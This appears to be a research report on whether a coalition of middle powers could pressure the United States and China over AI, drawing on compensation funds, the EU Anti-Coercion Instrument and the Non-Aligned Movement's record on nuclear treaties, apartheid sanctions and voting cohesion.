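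A country's convictions can also change when its government does. The average successful sanctions case in Hufbauer and colleagues' data lasted 4.4 years, which is longer than many parliaments last. During that time, companies losing business would lobby their governments to leave the bloc. MIRI expects such reluctance to spread between countries, because even responsible companies would fear competition from careless ones outside the agreement.

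### Compensation

Members could instead compensate one another for the damage. In the worked example, a threat of 2.25 against one of 20 members would fail if the other 19 each contributed about 0.12. They would have good reason to contribute, since that member's restraint is worth 1 to each of them. A fund would also make it harder for the target to threaten members, because it would have to inflict more damage than the fund could cover.

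Compensation might be affordable. ASML's sales in the third quarter of 2026 came to almost €12 billion, or about €47 billion at an annual rate. Replacing all of that would take less than 0.3% of the GDP of the smallest coalition that could meet the agreement's economic condition, and it would be far more than ASML needed, because its costs would also fall. But broad American tariffs on Dutch or German exports could cost much more, and no fund could replace American military protection for South Korea and Taiwan.

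Payments can also cause disputes. Nordhaus excluded them from the climate club because members might keep forming new majorities to change the shares. If any majority can redivide the money, no division is stable. Suppose three regions have a surplus of 300 and agree to take 100 each. Two of them can then vote to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, and the third can respond by offering one of them a better deal.

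A coalition could reduce this problem by agreeing on a formula before any retaliation began. For example, the fund might cover a fixed share of lost exports, with members contributing in proportion to GDP. Members would still argue about which losses the retaliation had caused. Poorer members might reasonably ask to be exempt from paying, which would leave more of the burden to richer members, who would also be likely to lose the most trade.

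### Joint retaliation and Europe's Anti-Coercion Instrument

Members could also promise to retaliate together. The EU already has a tool for this, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023. It applies when another country uses trade or investment measures to force the EU or one of its member states to change a policy. An American tariff meant to make the Netherlands resume deliveries of chipmaking machines would closely fit that description. The EU could respond by restricting trade in goods and services, investment, or access to public contracts.

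The European Commission first examines the case, and then member governments decide by qualified majority whether it counts as coercion. A qualified majority is at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The Commission must then try to negotiate an end to the pressure before it can propose countermeasures.

The instrument's biggest test so far came in January 2026. Trump announced a 10% tariff on eight European countries, six of them in the EU, to start in two weeks. It would rise to 25% in June and last until the United States could buy Greenland. President Macron of France asked the EU to activate the instrument, which it had never used, according to Fortune (2026). Associated Press (2026) reported a few days later that most of the 27 governments were sceptical. SWP (2026), a German research institute, estimated that countermeasures would take four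 to six months even if the EU started within two weeks, though the process could go faster with enough political will.

The threat soon subsided without the EU triggering the instrument. Its supporters can argue that the prospect of European retaliation helped, since the EU was also preparing ordinary tariffs. But Trump had other reasons to stop, including the risk to NATO, so the episode is weak evidence of how well the instrument deters. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, had argued that merely triggering it would show that Europe was united, and that not triggering it would signal the opposite.

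Coercion usually affects only a few countries. The Global Trade Policy Observatory's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a November 2026 paper by Lukas Schaupp, lists 27 publicly documented episodes against EU members since 2016. Even the broadest directly affected only seven members, fewer than half of the 15 needed. Twelve EU members do not appear in the list. In every case, governments that had escaped the pressure would have had to vote for a step that might bring it on them.

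Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026), in *Europe needs new trade tools*, argue that Europe already has a powerful enough tool against coercion but lacks the will to use it. Schaupp's own paper shows that the rules matter too, because they make governments argue about retaliation before anyone has proposed any. Schaupp recommends that the Commission alone decide whether coercion has taken place, and that it be required to investigate when published indicators are met. Governments would still control the countermeasures.

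An AI coalition could use the same division. Its officials could certify that a member was under attack, which would automatically release money from the compensation fund, and governments would vote only on whether to retaliate. The victim would get help quickly even if other members hesitated to retaliate. The European Commission plans to present a similar solidarity mechanism in December 2026 for EU members facing coercion or trade retaliation.

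Joint retaliation would be much harder outside the EU. The EU's members share a trade policy, a budget and a court, and have decades of practice at bargaining with one another. Japan, India and Brazil share none of these with Europe, so they would need to create a common procedure before the first threat. They would also be promising to retaliate against two economies at once, on behalf of countries that some of them trade little with.

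## What did the Non-Aligned Movement achieve on disarmament and sanctions?

The members of the Non-Aligned Movement, chinscratch's model for an AI bloc, had little money and few weapons. In the 1960s they tried to restrain the two nuclear superpowers, and for three decades they campaigned for sanctions against South Africa. They and other countries outside the Cold War blocs won substantive changes to one important nuclear treaty. But they did not get either superpower to give up a weapon it wanted, and South Africa withstood their sanctions for more than twenty years, until Western banks and governments joined in.

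### From Bandung to Belgrade

In April 1955, leaders from 29 Asian and African countries, most of them newly independent, met in the Indonesian city of Bandung to oppose colonialism and promote cooperation. Some of these countries were aligned, including Communist China and Turkey, a member of NATO.

In *Non-Alignment, 1946–1965* (2020), the historian Lorenz Lüthi credits Josip Broz Tito of Yugoslavia and Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt with establishing the Movement, although Jawaharlal Nehru of India had done much to develop the idea of staying out of both blocs. Lüthi treats as a myth the popular story that the Movement began when the three men met on the Adriatic island of Brioni in July 1956. Nehru considered the meeting a "friendly call" and spent the next four years resisting requests from Tito and Nasser for a larger conference.

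They got their conference in 1961, as tension over Berlin raised fears of a world war. Delegates met in Cairo that June to decide whom to invite, and agreed on five conditions. A member should:

- follow an independent policy based on coexistence and non-alignment, or be moving towards one
- consistently support movements for national independence
- belong to no multilateral military alliance formed for great-power conflicts
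- have no bilateral or regional defence pact made deliberately for such conflicts
- host no foreign bases granted for such conflicts.

Similar conditions would exclude most of the countries with chokepoints, since the Netherlands and Germany belong to NATO, and Japan and South Korea have defence treaties with the United States. An AI bloc would therefore struggle to recruit these countries while copying the Movement's neutrality.

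Twenty-five countries took part in the first summit, in Belgrade from 1 to 6 September 1961. Besides Tito, Nasser and Nehru, the most prominent leaders were Sukarno of Indonesia and Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana. In a joint declaration, the participants said that they "do not wish to form a new bloc and cannot be a bloc". Several leaders feared that a bloc would limit their freedom to judge each dispute for themselves. Sirimavo Bandaranaike, the prime minister of Ceylon (now Sri Lanka), asked for a regular way to consult between summits, but the conference did not create one.

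Dinkel argues in *The Non-Aligned Movement and the North-South Conflict* that an institutionalised movement emerged only in the 1970s. It has since grown to 121 members, according to NTI's *Non-Aligned Movement (NAM)*, but still has no constitution or permanent secretariat. A sanctions bloc would need far more organisation.

### The appeals of 1961

The Movement faced its first challenge on the eve of the Belgrade summit, when the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that the Soviet Union would resume nuclear tests, ending a pause that it, the United States and Britain had kept since 1958. Several leaders told the conference that they were shocked. Tito said he could understand the Soviet reasons and was more surprised by the timing. The final declaration asked all countries to return to the pause but did not criticise the Soviet Union for breaking it.

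The American anti-nuclear campaigner Homer Jack attended the conference as an observer and soon afterwards wrote a pamphlet, *Belgrade*, in which he called this a double standard. He thought the conference would have been much more outspoken if the West had tested first. He found little evidence that the members were pro-Soviet, and suggested that some of them feared Soviet military power. Others were preoccupied with colonialism, which they associated with the West.

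The conference also sent identical letters to Khrushchev and President Kennedy, urging them to negotiate directly. Nehru and Nkrumah took one to Moscow, while Sukarno and Modibo Keita of Mali took the other to Washington. In *Letter to the Presidents of Indonesia and Mali*, Kennedy (1961) promised only to use "existing and appropriate channels" to look for a way out of the impasse. Khrushchev replied more warmly that Soviet views coincided in many respects with those in the letter.

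Neither leader stopped testing. The United States announced new underground tests before the conference ended. On 30 October the Soviet Union exploded the most powerful bomb ever tested, three days after the UN General Assembly had asked it not to. Disarmament talks between the two countries did resume in September, but both sides had their own reasons to avoid a war over Berlin.

The conference did have some influence on American diplomacy. Shortly before it opened, Kennedy sent the chief American test-ban negotiator back to Geneva with new proposals, partly to convince the non-aligned countries that the United States was serious. Their mild reaction to the Soviet tests then disappointed him so much that, on signing that year's foreign aid bill, he asked officials to give special attention to countries that shared America's view of the world. Jack also mentions reports that Washington was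 reconsidering aid to Yugoslavia and to a large dam project in Ghana. A superpower could thus punish members for not criticizing its rival strongly enough, long before they tried anything as costly as sanctions.

### Eight countries in Geneva

In 1962, countries outside the two blocs got a regular part in disarmament talks through the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament in Geneva. It had five members from each bloc and eight others: Brazil, Burma, Egypt, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria and Sweden. People usually called these eight non-aligned, but only Burma, Egypt, Ethiopia and India had been full participants in the Belgrade conference. Brazil had sent an observer, Nigeria had publicly declined to attend, and Sweden was a neutral European country. So countries outside the Movement did some of the work that people credit to it.

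The committee's most urgent subject was a ban on nuclear tests. According to the United Nations, Nehru had been the first statesman to propose stopping them, in April 1954. Governments could detect explosions in the air from far away, but they had difficulty distinguishing a small underground test from an earthquake. The United States and Britain wanted international monitoring posts and inspections each year. The Soviet Union considered inspections a cover for spying and insisted that each country's own instruments were enough.

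On 16 April 1962 the eight offered a compromise in a joint memorandum. Countries would use their own monitoring stations and report to an international commission of scientists, which could ask for more information about a suspicious event and might visit the site by invitation. The eight did not make clear whether a government could refuse to invite the commission. This made the memorandum easier for both sides to accept as a starting point but left the main disagreement unsettled.

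In the US State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee*, sent a month later, the negotiators reported that for four weeks they had addressed almost all their statements on the test ban to the memorandum, without abandoning any part of the American position. The Soviet Union claimed to accept the memorandum as a basis for talks, so the Americans wanted to give the impression that they were exploring it seriously too.

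The two sides moved closer over the summer. In October, Burma's delegate said at the United Nations' *First Committee, 1249th Meeting* (1962) that the memorandum had "certainly unfrozen the situation". The Soviet Union now accepted that the commission could visit its territory if invited. The United States and Britain had accepted the idea of national stations and wanted fewer inspections than before. But Burma was judging its own proposal, and better American methods for detecting underground explosions probably explain much of the Western change. On 6 November the General Assembly endorsed the memorandum as a basis for negotiation and asked for an end to all tests by 1 January 1963, but the United States was testing underground again by February.

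### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed a treaty in Moscow in July 1963, without the eight non-aligned countries. It avoided the inspection problem by banning nuclear tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground tests could continue, so the commission of scientists that the eight had proposed was never needed.

Some non-aligned governments had opposed a ban that still allowed underground tests. Burma had warned that a partial ban would probably not last unless the leaders of the nuclear powers also promised to stop testing underground. Ceylon objected that a partial ban would reduce radioactive fallout but let the arms race continue. The treaty is still in force, despite Burma's warning, but the arms race did continue, as Ceylon had predicted. The United States and the Soviet Union conducted most of their nuclear tests after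 signing the treaty.

The superpowers had their own reasons to sign the treaty. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both, and American families worried about fallout in milk. In a chapter of Lottaz and Iwama's *Neutral Europe and the Creation of the Nonproliferation Regime* (2024), the historian Jonathan Hunt emphasises that both also wanted to isolate China, which was about to test its first bomb. A month before the treaty, American officials recommended building a worldwide coalition, including important non-aligned countries, to treat any country that tested above ground as an outcast. The wife of the Soviet foreign minister praised the treaty as "a basis on which to call them to account".

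Individuals may have mattered as much as the eight governments. The Peace and Health Blog's *From the partial test ban treaty to a nuclear weapons free world* (2023) gives much of the credit to Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor who carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev. In late May 1963, with the Geneva committee deadlocked over inspections, 34 American senators proposed that the United States offer a partial ban, according to the IAEA. The eight helped keep the talks going, and years of non-aligned protest made testing harder to defend, but the three powers would probably have reached much the same treaty without the memorandum.

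Non-aligned opinion may have had more effect on China. At the Movement's second summit, held in Cairo in October 1964, nearly half of the world's independent countries said they were ready not to make nuclear weapons and urged everyone to join the test ban. Hunt finds that China's leaders, who wanted influence in Asia and Africa, considered calling off their first nuclear test because of the likely damage to their reputation, but they carried it out six days after the summit closed.

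### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the best evidence that weaker countries could change what the superpowers signed. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons, and would have tried without encouragement. But they needed other countries to sign, because the treaty could work only if the countries that might build bombs promised not to.

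The eight therefore had something to bargain with. In 1965 the General Assembly adopted principles they had proposed for the treaty, including "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between countries with nuclear weapons and those without. While the superpowers argued over whether West Germany could share control of NATO's weapons, the eight worked out what this balance should include. The table is based mainly on Hunt's account.

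| Request | Main supporters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Help with peaceful nuclear energy | Mexico | Accepted in Article IV |
| A duty to negotiate on disarmament | Mexico, Sweden, India | Accepted in Article VI, without a deadline |
| A right to create regions free of nuclear weapons | Mexico | Accepted in Article VII |
| A ban on all nuclear tests | Sweden | Left out of the treaty's obligations |
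| An end to producing nuclear material for weapons | Sweden | Refused |
| Compulsory inspection of the nuclear powers' civilian sites | Sweden, Egypt | Refused |
| A halt to making and improving existing weapons | Mexico | Refused |
| Protection against nuclear threats | India, Egypt | Left to a weaker Security Council resolution |

The superpowers accepted minor requests and refused those that would have limited their own arsenals. They made their final concessions in May and June 1968, when they were unsure how many countries would support the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the General Assembly. The American ambassador counted 80 reliable votes and the Soviet ambassador 60. Alfonso García Robles of Mexico told them that a few changes would bring the total above 100. The superpowers strengthened the treaty's promise of technical help but would not agree to stop making and improving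 nuclear weapons. The Assembly approved the treaty with more than 90 votes.

Alva Myrdal, the Swedish negotiator, called the disarmament article a "promissory note". The nuclear powers were slow to fulfil it, and the number of nuclear warheads in the world rose from about 40,000 in 1968 to about 70,000 by 1986. The article still gave other governments a legal basis for complaint, which they have used at the treaty's review conferences ever since, but no way to enforce the commitment.

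Mexico and Sweden, which won or attempted most of the changes, never joined the Movement. India, its largest member, refused to sign the treaty because it let five countries keep nuclear weapons and barred all others from having them. India tested its own nuclear device in 1974. The treaty is therefore clearer evidence that a few skilled middle powers can improve a superpower agreement than that a large bloc can.

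### Sanctions against apartheid South Africa

Sanctions required members to do more than give speeches and vote. Their main target was apartheid, the system under which South Africa's white minority ruled the country and segregated its people by race. The Belgrade conference condemned apartheid in 1961 but adopted no concrete measures against it.

That changed on 6 November 1962, the same day as the vote on nuclear tests. African and Asian countries led the General Assembly in asking all UN members to break off diplomatic relations with South Africa, boycott its goods, stop exporting to it, and close their ports and airports to its ships and aircraft. The resolution passed by 67 votes to 16, with 23 abstentions. It was not binding, and its opponents included Britain, the United States, France and Japan, which traded far more with South Africa than most of the countries that voted for the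 resolution.

India had banned trade with South Africa as early as 1946. Many African governments refused to let South African airliners fly over their territory, so the planes had to go around the continent's western coast. Such measures were inconvenient, but South Africa could still sell gold, diamonds and minerals to rich countries and borrow from their banks. Only the Security Council could make sanctions compulsory, and Britain, the United States and France could veto them. They accepted a compulsory arms embargo in 1977 but blocked wider economic sanctions.

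Oil was the non-aligned countries' strongest source of leverage over South Africa, because the country had almost no oil of its own. Arab producers stopped selling to it in 1973. Iran replaced most of the lost supply until its 1979 revolution, after which the new government joined both the embargo and the Movement.

South Africa still got oil despite the embargo. It made fuel from coal, stored crude in disused mines, and paid traders to hide where their cargoes were going. The Shipping Research Bureau, a Dutch group that tracked tankers, identified hundreds of secret deliveries. Much of the oil came from Gulf states whose governments officially supported the embargo.

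Evading the oil embargo was expensive, however. President P. W. Botha said in 1986 that South Africa had paid an extra 22 billion rand for oil between 1973 and 1984. That would be roughly 3% of its national income in those years, close to the average cost of the successful sanctions in Hufbauer and colleagues' data. Botha may have exaggerated, but if the figure is approximately right, the developing countries' embargo did substantial economic damage despite the evasion, but the government still kept apartheid.

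### Exposed neighbours

South Africa's neighbours could not safely apply the sanctions in full. Lesotho is surrounded by South Africa and was in a customs union with it, along with Botswana and Swaziland (now Eswatini). Zambia and Zimbabwe sent much of their trade through South African ports. Other African governments generally accepted that the most dependent countries could not apply the full boycott. Malawi, a member of the Movement, went further and kept full diplomatic relations with South Africa.

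South Africa's neighbours had good reason to be careful. In January 1986, it blockaded Lesotho to make Lesotho expel members of the African National Congress (ANC), the main movement against apartheid. Lesotho's army overthrew the government within three weeks, and the new rulers began deporting ANC members.

At its summit in Harare that September, the Movement set up the AFRICA Fund to help southern African countries withstand such pressure and to support the liberation movements. AFRICA stood for Action for Resisting Invasion, Colonialism and Apartheid. India chaired the fund, and members gave much of their aid as goods instead of cash. The fund came 24 years after the first call for sanctions, and it was too small to replace the trade routes through South Africa.

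Exemptions kept vulnerable countries in the campaign without doing it much harm, since Lesotho and Botswana bought only a small share of South Africa's exports. An AI coalition could not exempt Taiwan and South Korea with so little harm, because it would need their chips.

### Western banks and governments join in

Pressure on South Africa increased sharply in the mid-1980s. Black South Africans were protesting in large numbers, and the government declared a state of emergency in July 1985. Within days, the American bank Chase Manhattan decided not to renew its short-term loans to South Africa, and other banks followed. South Africa owed foreigners about $24 billion, more than half of it due within a year. On 1 September, it suspended repayments of most of this debt.

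In 1986 the US Congress banned new investment in South Africa and imports of its coal, steel, uranium and farm products, overriding President Reagan's veto. The European Community, Japan and several Commonwealth countries also adopted sanctions, many of them weaker. These countries had much more to withhold than the non-aligned ones, because they bought South Africa's exports and financed its economy.

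The banks acted because they feared losing their money and because American churches, students and city governments were pressing them to withdraw, not simply to obey the UN. The non-aligned countries had helped create that pressure by raising apartheid at the UN every year since the early 1960s. The scholar Audie Klotz argued in the 1990s that a growing international belief in racial equality led governments to impose sanctions even when doing so went against their economic interests.

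President F. W. de Klerk legalised the ANC and released Nelson Mandela in February 1990, and South Africa held its first election open to all races in 1994. Scholars disagree about how much sanctions contributed to ending apartheid. The economist Philip Levy argued in 1999 that they probably deserve little credit. He pointed instead to black resistance, the economic waste caused by apartheid, and the collapse of Soviet communism, which made the ANC seem less threatening to white South Africans. Others give more weight to the loss of foreign loans, because it made the waste harder to afford.

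Almost everyone agrees that resistance inside South Africa was essential. This matters because the forum proposal includes the hope that frightened voters in the United States and China will reinforce the bloc. The campaign was also an easier case than AI would be, because South Africa had a medium-sized economy and could not retaliate against the countries that eventually hurt it most. The non-aligned countries waited for the superpowers to join in, which an AI coalition could not do because the superpowers would be its targets.

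### The New International Economic Order

By the end of the 1960s the Movement had largely stopped trying to mediate between the superpowers. The Vietnam War and continuing colonial rule in southern Africa had made its members more hostile to the United States, and they turned their attention to the division between rich and poor countries.

*Reinvigorating the Non-Aligned Movement for the Post-COVID-19 Era* (Li, Uribe and Danish, 2023) traces many of developing countries' economic demands to a summit in Lusaka in 1970. In May 1974, months after the Arab oil embargo had shown how much leverage producers could have, the General Assembly adopted a declaration on a New International Economic Order without a vote. Developing countries demanded higher and steadier prices for their raw materials, control over foreign companies, easier access to technology and rich countries' markets, and more say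 in international finance. Dinkel places the Movement's heyday in this conflict between North and South.

The demands produced long negotiations but little redistribution. Governments agreed in 1980 to create a fund to stabilise commodity prices, but it began work only in 1989 and was far smaller than its supporters had wanted. Higher oil prices had hurt many of the Movement's own members, which borrowed to pay for oil. When interest rates rose and a debt crisis began in 1982, these members needed help from Western banks and the International Monetary Fund. They could outvote rich countries in the General Assembly, but had to accept the lenders' terms because those countries controlled the money.

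### Setting the agenda and forcing a change

The Movement's members were best at making a subject hard to avoid, and they and their partners sometimes drafted wording that powerful states later adopted. An AI bloc might do the same by preparing an inspection plan before the United States and China wanted one. If a serious accident frightened both governments, they could quickly adopt parts of it. The plan would be valuable even if the bloc never imposed a sanction, though the fate of the 1962 memorandum suggests that the two governments might adopt only the easiest parts.

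Countries outside the blocs had more power in 1968, when the superpowers needed their signatures on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and China could need other countries in a similar way if they agreed to stop the spread of dangerous AI, because they would want those countries to control their own chips and admit inspectors. In return, middle powers could ask for access to safe AI and limits on the two leaders. To avoid another open-ended promise, they would need deadlines and a right to withdraw their cooperation if the leaders missed them.

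None of this would help much if the superpowers preferred to keep racing, which is when the bloc would need sanctions most. The Movement's record provides little evidence about that case, because its members never jointly sanctioned either superpower. The closest they came was the 1973 oil embargo, which the Arab members imposed on the United States without the other members.

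## What held the Non-Aligned Movement together, and where did it split?

The Non-Aligned Movement has survived for 65 years partly because it requires little of its members. They generally agree that great powers should not dominate weaker countries, and they have voted together on hundreds of UN resolutions. But they have often split when a dispute involved their own security or their relations with a superpower, and an AI sanctions bloc would involve both.

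### Cheap to join, impossible to enforce

The Movement has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat, so it places no legal duties on its members and has no staff to check what they do. The leader who hosts a summit becomes chair until the next one, usually about three years later. According to NTI, the chair's foreign ministry and UN mission handle the administration between summits, and a Coordinating Bureau of ambassadors meets in New York.

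Members decide by consensus, which requires substantial agreement but not unanimity. According to *The Iranian Nuclear Imbroglio and the NAM Summit*, a paper on the 2012 summit from the Indian defence institute IDSA, a 1995 document on the Movement's methods states this explicitly. Members can record a reservation about any part of a text they dislike. A government can therefore accept a joint position in New York, vote against it in Vienna, and remain a member in good standing.

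The Movement has been almost as relaxed about its conditions for membership. The Philippines joined in 1993 despite its 1951 defence treaty with the United States. After Egypt made peace with Israel in 1979, Arab members wanted that year's summit to suspend Egypt, but the summit passed the question to the Coordinating Bureau and Egypt remained a member.

The risk to the Movement was that members would lose interest. NTI counts 35 heads of state at the 2012 summit and only ten at the next one, in 2016. Free-riding was never a threat, because members gave up almost nothing by belonging and so had nothing to gain by leaving.

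An AI bloc with these rules would be easy to form but of little use for sanctions. A member could endorse an embargo on chipmaking machines, record a reservation about its own exports, and keep selling the machines.

### Members at war

The Movement was barely a year old when China attacked India, one of its most important members, in October 1962. Few other members took India's side, even though China did not belong to the Movement. In December, Burma, Cambodia, Ceylon, Egypt, Ghana and Indonesia met in Colombo and proposed terms for a settlement without naming an aggressor. Nkrumah of Ghana had already protested to Britain about its offer of military aid to India.

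The six had reasons to be careful. Burma shared a long border with China, and Indonesia and Cambodia had good relations with it. They also hoped to mediate, which would have been harder if they had condemned one side. But their caution didn't help India while Chinese troops were advancing, and on 19 November Nehru asked President Kennedy for 12 squadrons of American fighter aircraft. China declared a ceasefire two days later. The lesson for an AI coalition is that a member under attack will turn to whoever can protect it, as India turned to a superpower in 1962.

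War between two members was worse. The Movement had chosen Baghdad to host its 1982 summit, but in September 1980 Iraq invaded Iran. A committee of Cuba, India, Zambia and the Palestine Liberation Organization tried to arrange peace and failed. Iran rejected Baghdad as the venue, and in July 1982 it bombed an oil refinery there, partly to show that the city was unsafe for visiting leaders. Iraq gave up hosting the summit, and India held it in March 1983. The war continued until both sides accepted a Security Council ceasefire in 1988.

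### The Soviet Union as a "natural ally"

Cuba became chair of the Movement when it hosted the 1979 summit in Havana. Fidel Castro wanted the Movement to recognise the Soviet Union and its allies as "natural allies", arguing that they had armed and financed liberation movements while Western countries had been the colonisers. Tito travelled to Havana to oppose this. He and others argued that a movement with a permanent ally was no longer non-aligned.

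The final declaration left out the phrase but criticised the United States at length. Burma, a founding member, left in protest and stayed out until 1992. A rotating chair prevents one country from leading permanently, but it gives each host a few years to push the group towards a superpower.

Castro's argument collapsed within months, when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, a member of the Movement, in late December 1979. On 14 January 1980 the UN General Assembly called for the immediate withdrawal of foreign troops by 104 votes to 18, with 18 abstentions. About 56 members of the Movement voted in favour, including Yugoslavia, Pakistan and Indonesia. Nine voted against, including Cuba, which chaired the Movement at the time. India, which bought most of its weapons from the Soviet Union, abstained.

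The vote is good evidence that most members would criticise a superpower for invading one of their own, even if that superpower had supported them against colonial rule. However, the majority had nothing to contribute beyond their votes. The vote also suggests that dependence can divide a bloc, since most of the nine members that voted against relied on Soviet weapons or aid. In an AI bloc, the equivalent members would be those that rely on American chips or protection.

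### The 1995 extension

The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave its non-nuclear members one strong source of leverage. Twenty-five years after it came into force, its parties had to decide by majority vote whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period. The nuclear powers wanted a permanent extension. The Movement's members made up most of the parties, so by voting together they could have demanded faster disarmament in return.

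Indonesia, which then chaired the Movement, proposed extending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty 25 years at a time, which would have let countries without nuclear weapons threaten to withhold renewal at the end of each period. The Movement's ministers met in Bandung in late April 1995, while the treaty conference was under way in New York, but could not agree on a common position. South Africa, which had joined the Movement the year before and had dismantled its own bombs, supported permanent extension. The United States also lobbied hard for it. Canada's resolution for permanent extension had more than 100 sponsors, while Indonesia's had 11.

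On 11 May the conference made the treaty permanent without a vote. Non-nuclear countries received disarmament principles, stronger review meetings, and a resolution on ridding the Middle East of nuclear weapons. None of these gave them a new way to penalise the nuclear powers for delaying disarmament.

Many members made this choice because they feared that neighbours might build bombs if the treaty lapsed. A threat to let it expire would have endangered them as well. An AI coalition could face the same difficulty if it threatened to withhold something its members also needed, such as chips.

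### Iran and the inspectors, 2005 and 2006

The Iranian nuclear dispute is closer to what an AI coalition would do, because members had to judge whether one of their own had broken an inspection agreement. The 35-member Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) usually decides by consensus. On 24 September 2005 it found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to one, with 12 abstentions, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Iran feels the heat*. Venezuela cast the vote against.

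India voted in favour, which surprised Iran. Outlook India counted two defections from the Movement, India and Singapore, but three other members, Ecuador, Ghana and Peru, also voted yes.

Two months earlier, the United States had promised India access to civilian nuclear technology, and observers linked this to India's vote. The Indian institute's paper denies that Western pressure explains India's policy and says India had its own reasons not to want a nuclear-armed Iran. Both explanations are probably partly right, but in either case the United States had offered India something it wanted more than the Movement's approval.

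On 4 February 2006 the board referred Iran to the Security Council by 27 votes to three, with five abstentions. Cuba, Syria and Venezuela voted against, and Algeria, Belarus, Indonesia, Libya and South Africa abstained. All eight belonged to the Movement, but eight other members, including India and Egypt, voted yes.

The Movement continued to issue joint statements that sounded sympathetic to Iran. In November 2005 envoys from Malaysia, Cuba and South Africa visited Tehran, praised its cooperation with the agency, and reaffirmed every country's right to peaceful nuclear technology. In 2008, however, American officials showed reporters two drafts from a ministerial meeting in Tehran and said that other members had deleted a passage supporting Iran's fuel programme, the Taipei Times reported. The officials had an interest in making Iran look isolated. When Iran hosted the 2012 summit, the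 final declaration asked other countries to respect Iran's choices on nuclear fuel.

The main study of this gap between statements and votes is William Potter and Gaukhar Mukhatzhanova's *Nuclear Politics and the Non-Aligned Movement: Principles vs Pragmatism* (2012). The Movement's principles on nuclear issues are disarmament, equal treatment and an undisputed right to civilian nuclear technology, but governments have set these aside for national interests, as India and Egypt did over Iran. Potter and Mukhatzhanova also find that a few members have tended to dominate the Movement's nuclear policy, so a joint statement may reflect the views of those governments more than those of the other hundred.

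The principle of equal treatment could make AI inspections harder. Many governments would probably insist on a right to peaceful AI, and a member under investigation could appeal to that right, as Iran did with nuclear technology. In 2010 Iran openly challenged the leadership of the IAEA's director general, with support from other members, according to Hibbs (2010). An AI inspection body would need protection from similar campaigns by the countries it inspected.

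### How cohesively members vote

The Movement looks much more united in studies of UN voting than in these disputes. *Group Cooperation in the UN General Assembly*, a master's thesis (Burtscher, 2025), compared dozens of groups from 2000 to 2020 using an agreement index, which is highest when all members vote the same way. For its size, the Movement was among the most cohesive. It scored slightly higher than the Group of 77 (G77), a coalition of 134 developing countries that shares many of its members and negotiates mainly on economic matters.

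More researchers have studied the G77 than the Non-Aligned Movement. *The endurance of the G77 in international relations* (Lees, 2023) cites Panke's figures, which show that the group's members voted together more than 75% of the time between 1999 and 2010. Lees attributes this to a shared ideology, formed in opposition to colonialism, that members continue to teach one another. Mexico, for example, changed its voting sharply after joining the group in 1965 and moved closer to the United States after leaving in the 1990s. But Mexico also entered a free trade agreement with the United States in 1994, so it may have left because its policy had already changed.

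Draguljić and Anspach (2025), in *Southern Solidarity*, analysed G77 votes from 1965 to 2022. They scored the group's cohesion on each resolution as

*C* = |*P* − 0.5| × 2 × 100,

where *P* is the share of members voting yes, and abstentions count as noes. The score is 100 if everyone votes the same way and 0 if the group splits in half. If 90% vote yes, it is 80.

The table applies their formula to three of the votes described above. It includes only Non-Aligned Movement members that voted or abstained, and the 1980 figures are approximate.

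| Vote | Yes | No | Abstained | Cohesion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan, General Assembly, January 1980 | 56 | 9 | 17 | 37 |
| Iran, IAEA board, September 2005 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 29 |
| Iran, IAEA board, February 2006 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 0 |

The two Iran votes involved few countries and don't represent the whole Movement. Still, in the February 2006 vote, which led to sanctions, its members on the board were as divided as the formula allows.

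Ordinary UN votes overstate unity because governments usually lose nothing by casting them and divisive proposals rarely reach a vote. Over 70% of General Assembly resolutions pass by consensus, and sponsors tend to put the rest to a vote only when they expect to win. Draguljić and Anspach therefore also interviewed three experienced G77 officials, who said that agreements were taking longer to reach and the texts were getting weaker. One used the word "suicide" to describe reaching consensus among 134 such different countries.

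In the voting data, richer members were generally slightly more likely to vote with the group, perhaps because they did more to set its agenda. But on nuclear weapons, Brazil, South Africa, India and China had about 90% lower odds of voting with the majority than otherwise similar countries. Draguljić and Anspach suggest that India and China were protecting their own arsenals. If countries with AI ambitions behaved the same way, the members with the most computing power would be the first to oppose limits on it.

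### Dye's argument about ideological glue

Barnaby Dye, a researcher at the German Council on Foreign Relations, argues in *The Chances for a “Middle Powers” Strategic Alignment Don’t Look Good* (2026) that the Non-Aligned Movement was held together by strategic interest and shared ideas. Its members had an interest in acting jointly because they were weak individually. Their shared ideas came from the experience of colonial rule. Many of the Movement's leaders had fought for independence, and dictators and democrats alike believed in sovereignty, non-interference and solidarity among poor countries. Interest in a new coalition grew after January 2026, when Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to unite, but Dye doubts that they can build anything as deep as the Movement.

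Today's middle powers include both former colonies and the countries that colonised them, and Dye expects this to matter in practice. European governments see treaties and alliances as sources of strength, while many governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America suspect that binding treaties will restrict them. The two groups also disagree about Russia, which threatens Europe but remains on good terms with India and South Africa. Nationalist parties could make any agreement short-lived.

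Dye's essay also describes a looser alternative, in which countries choose issue by issue which arrangements to join. The scholar Amitav Acharya compares this to a cinema with many screens. Countries might agree on how to govern AI and still disagree about imposing sanctions. This would be bad for a sanctions bloc, because members could agree on every red line and then refuse to act when a superpower crossed one.

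Others share these doubts. Özgür Ünlühisarcıklı writes in GMF's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment*, a mid-2026 collection of short essays, that there is no "Middle-Powers Movement" and that most of these countries would prefer to cooperate with Washington. Dworkin, Loss and Puglierin (2026) find in *After the Rupture* that middle powers' joint initiatives are mostly fragmented and opportunistic.

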